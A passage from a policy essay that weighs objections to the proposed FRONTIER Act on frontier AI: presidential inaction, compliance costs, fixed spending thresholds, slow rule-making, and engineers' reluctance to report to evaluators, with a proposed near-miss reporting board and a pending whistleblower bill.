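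A president might also prevent a regulator from acting. A Commerce Secretary who wanted American companies to stay ahead might never issue an emergency order, no matter how many referrals arrived. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by letting state attorneys general, who do not work for the president, sue over violations of the audit and reporting rules, though they could not order a halt themselves.

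Regulation can also protect large companies from smaller competitors. If compliance cost $20 million, it would add 2% to the costs of a developer that spent $1 billion but only 0.2% to those of one that spent $10 billion. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act reply that tying its duties to development spending spares smaller innovators, according to the Office of Rep. Obernolte. That answers most of the objection, since few start-ups spend $1 billion in three years. But the bill lets officials raise the thresholds and not lower them, so if training gets cheaper, a small company with a dangerous model could escape most of the bill's duties until Congress changed the law.

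Rules do take time to write. The FRONTIER Act would give officials 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and companies up to a year to arrange their first audits. Companies might release several new models in that time. To keep oversight current, the bill would require officials to review the framework rules every year and to revoke an evaluator's licence if its methods become obsolete. Private bodies can be slow too. The accounting standard-setters that Gadinis admires took 28 years to become independent of their industry.

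The objection I find most persuasive is that people will be less candid with an evaluator who may have to report them to the government. An engineer who mentions a worrying test result might set off a referral within 72 hours and delay a product that her colleagues have worked on for a year. An AI law could divide the work as NASA and the FAA do. Near-miss reports would go to a board like Markey's, while the Commerce Department would issue orders and fines and could waive some fines for companies that report promptly.

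The engineer would still need legal protection from dismissal. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a House bill that Obernolte introduced and Lieu cosponsored, went to a committee in May 2025. By late November 2026, the committee had not yet met to amend and vote on it.
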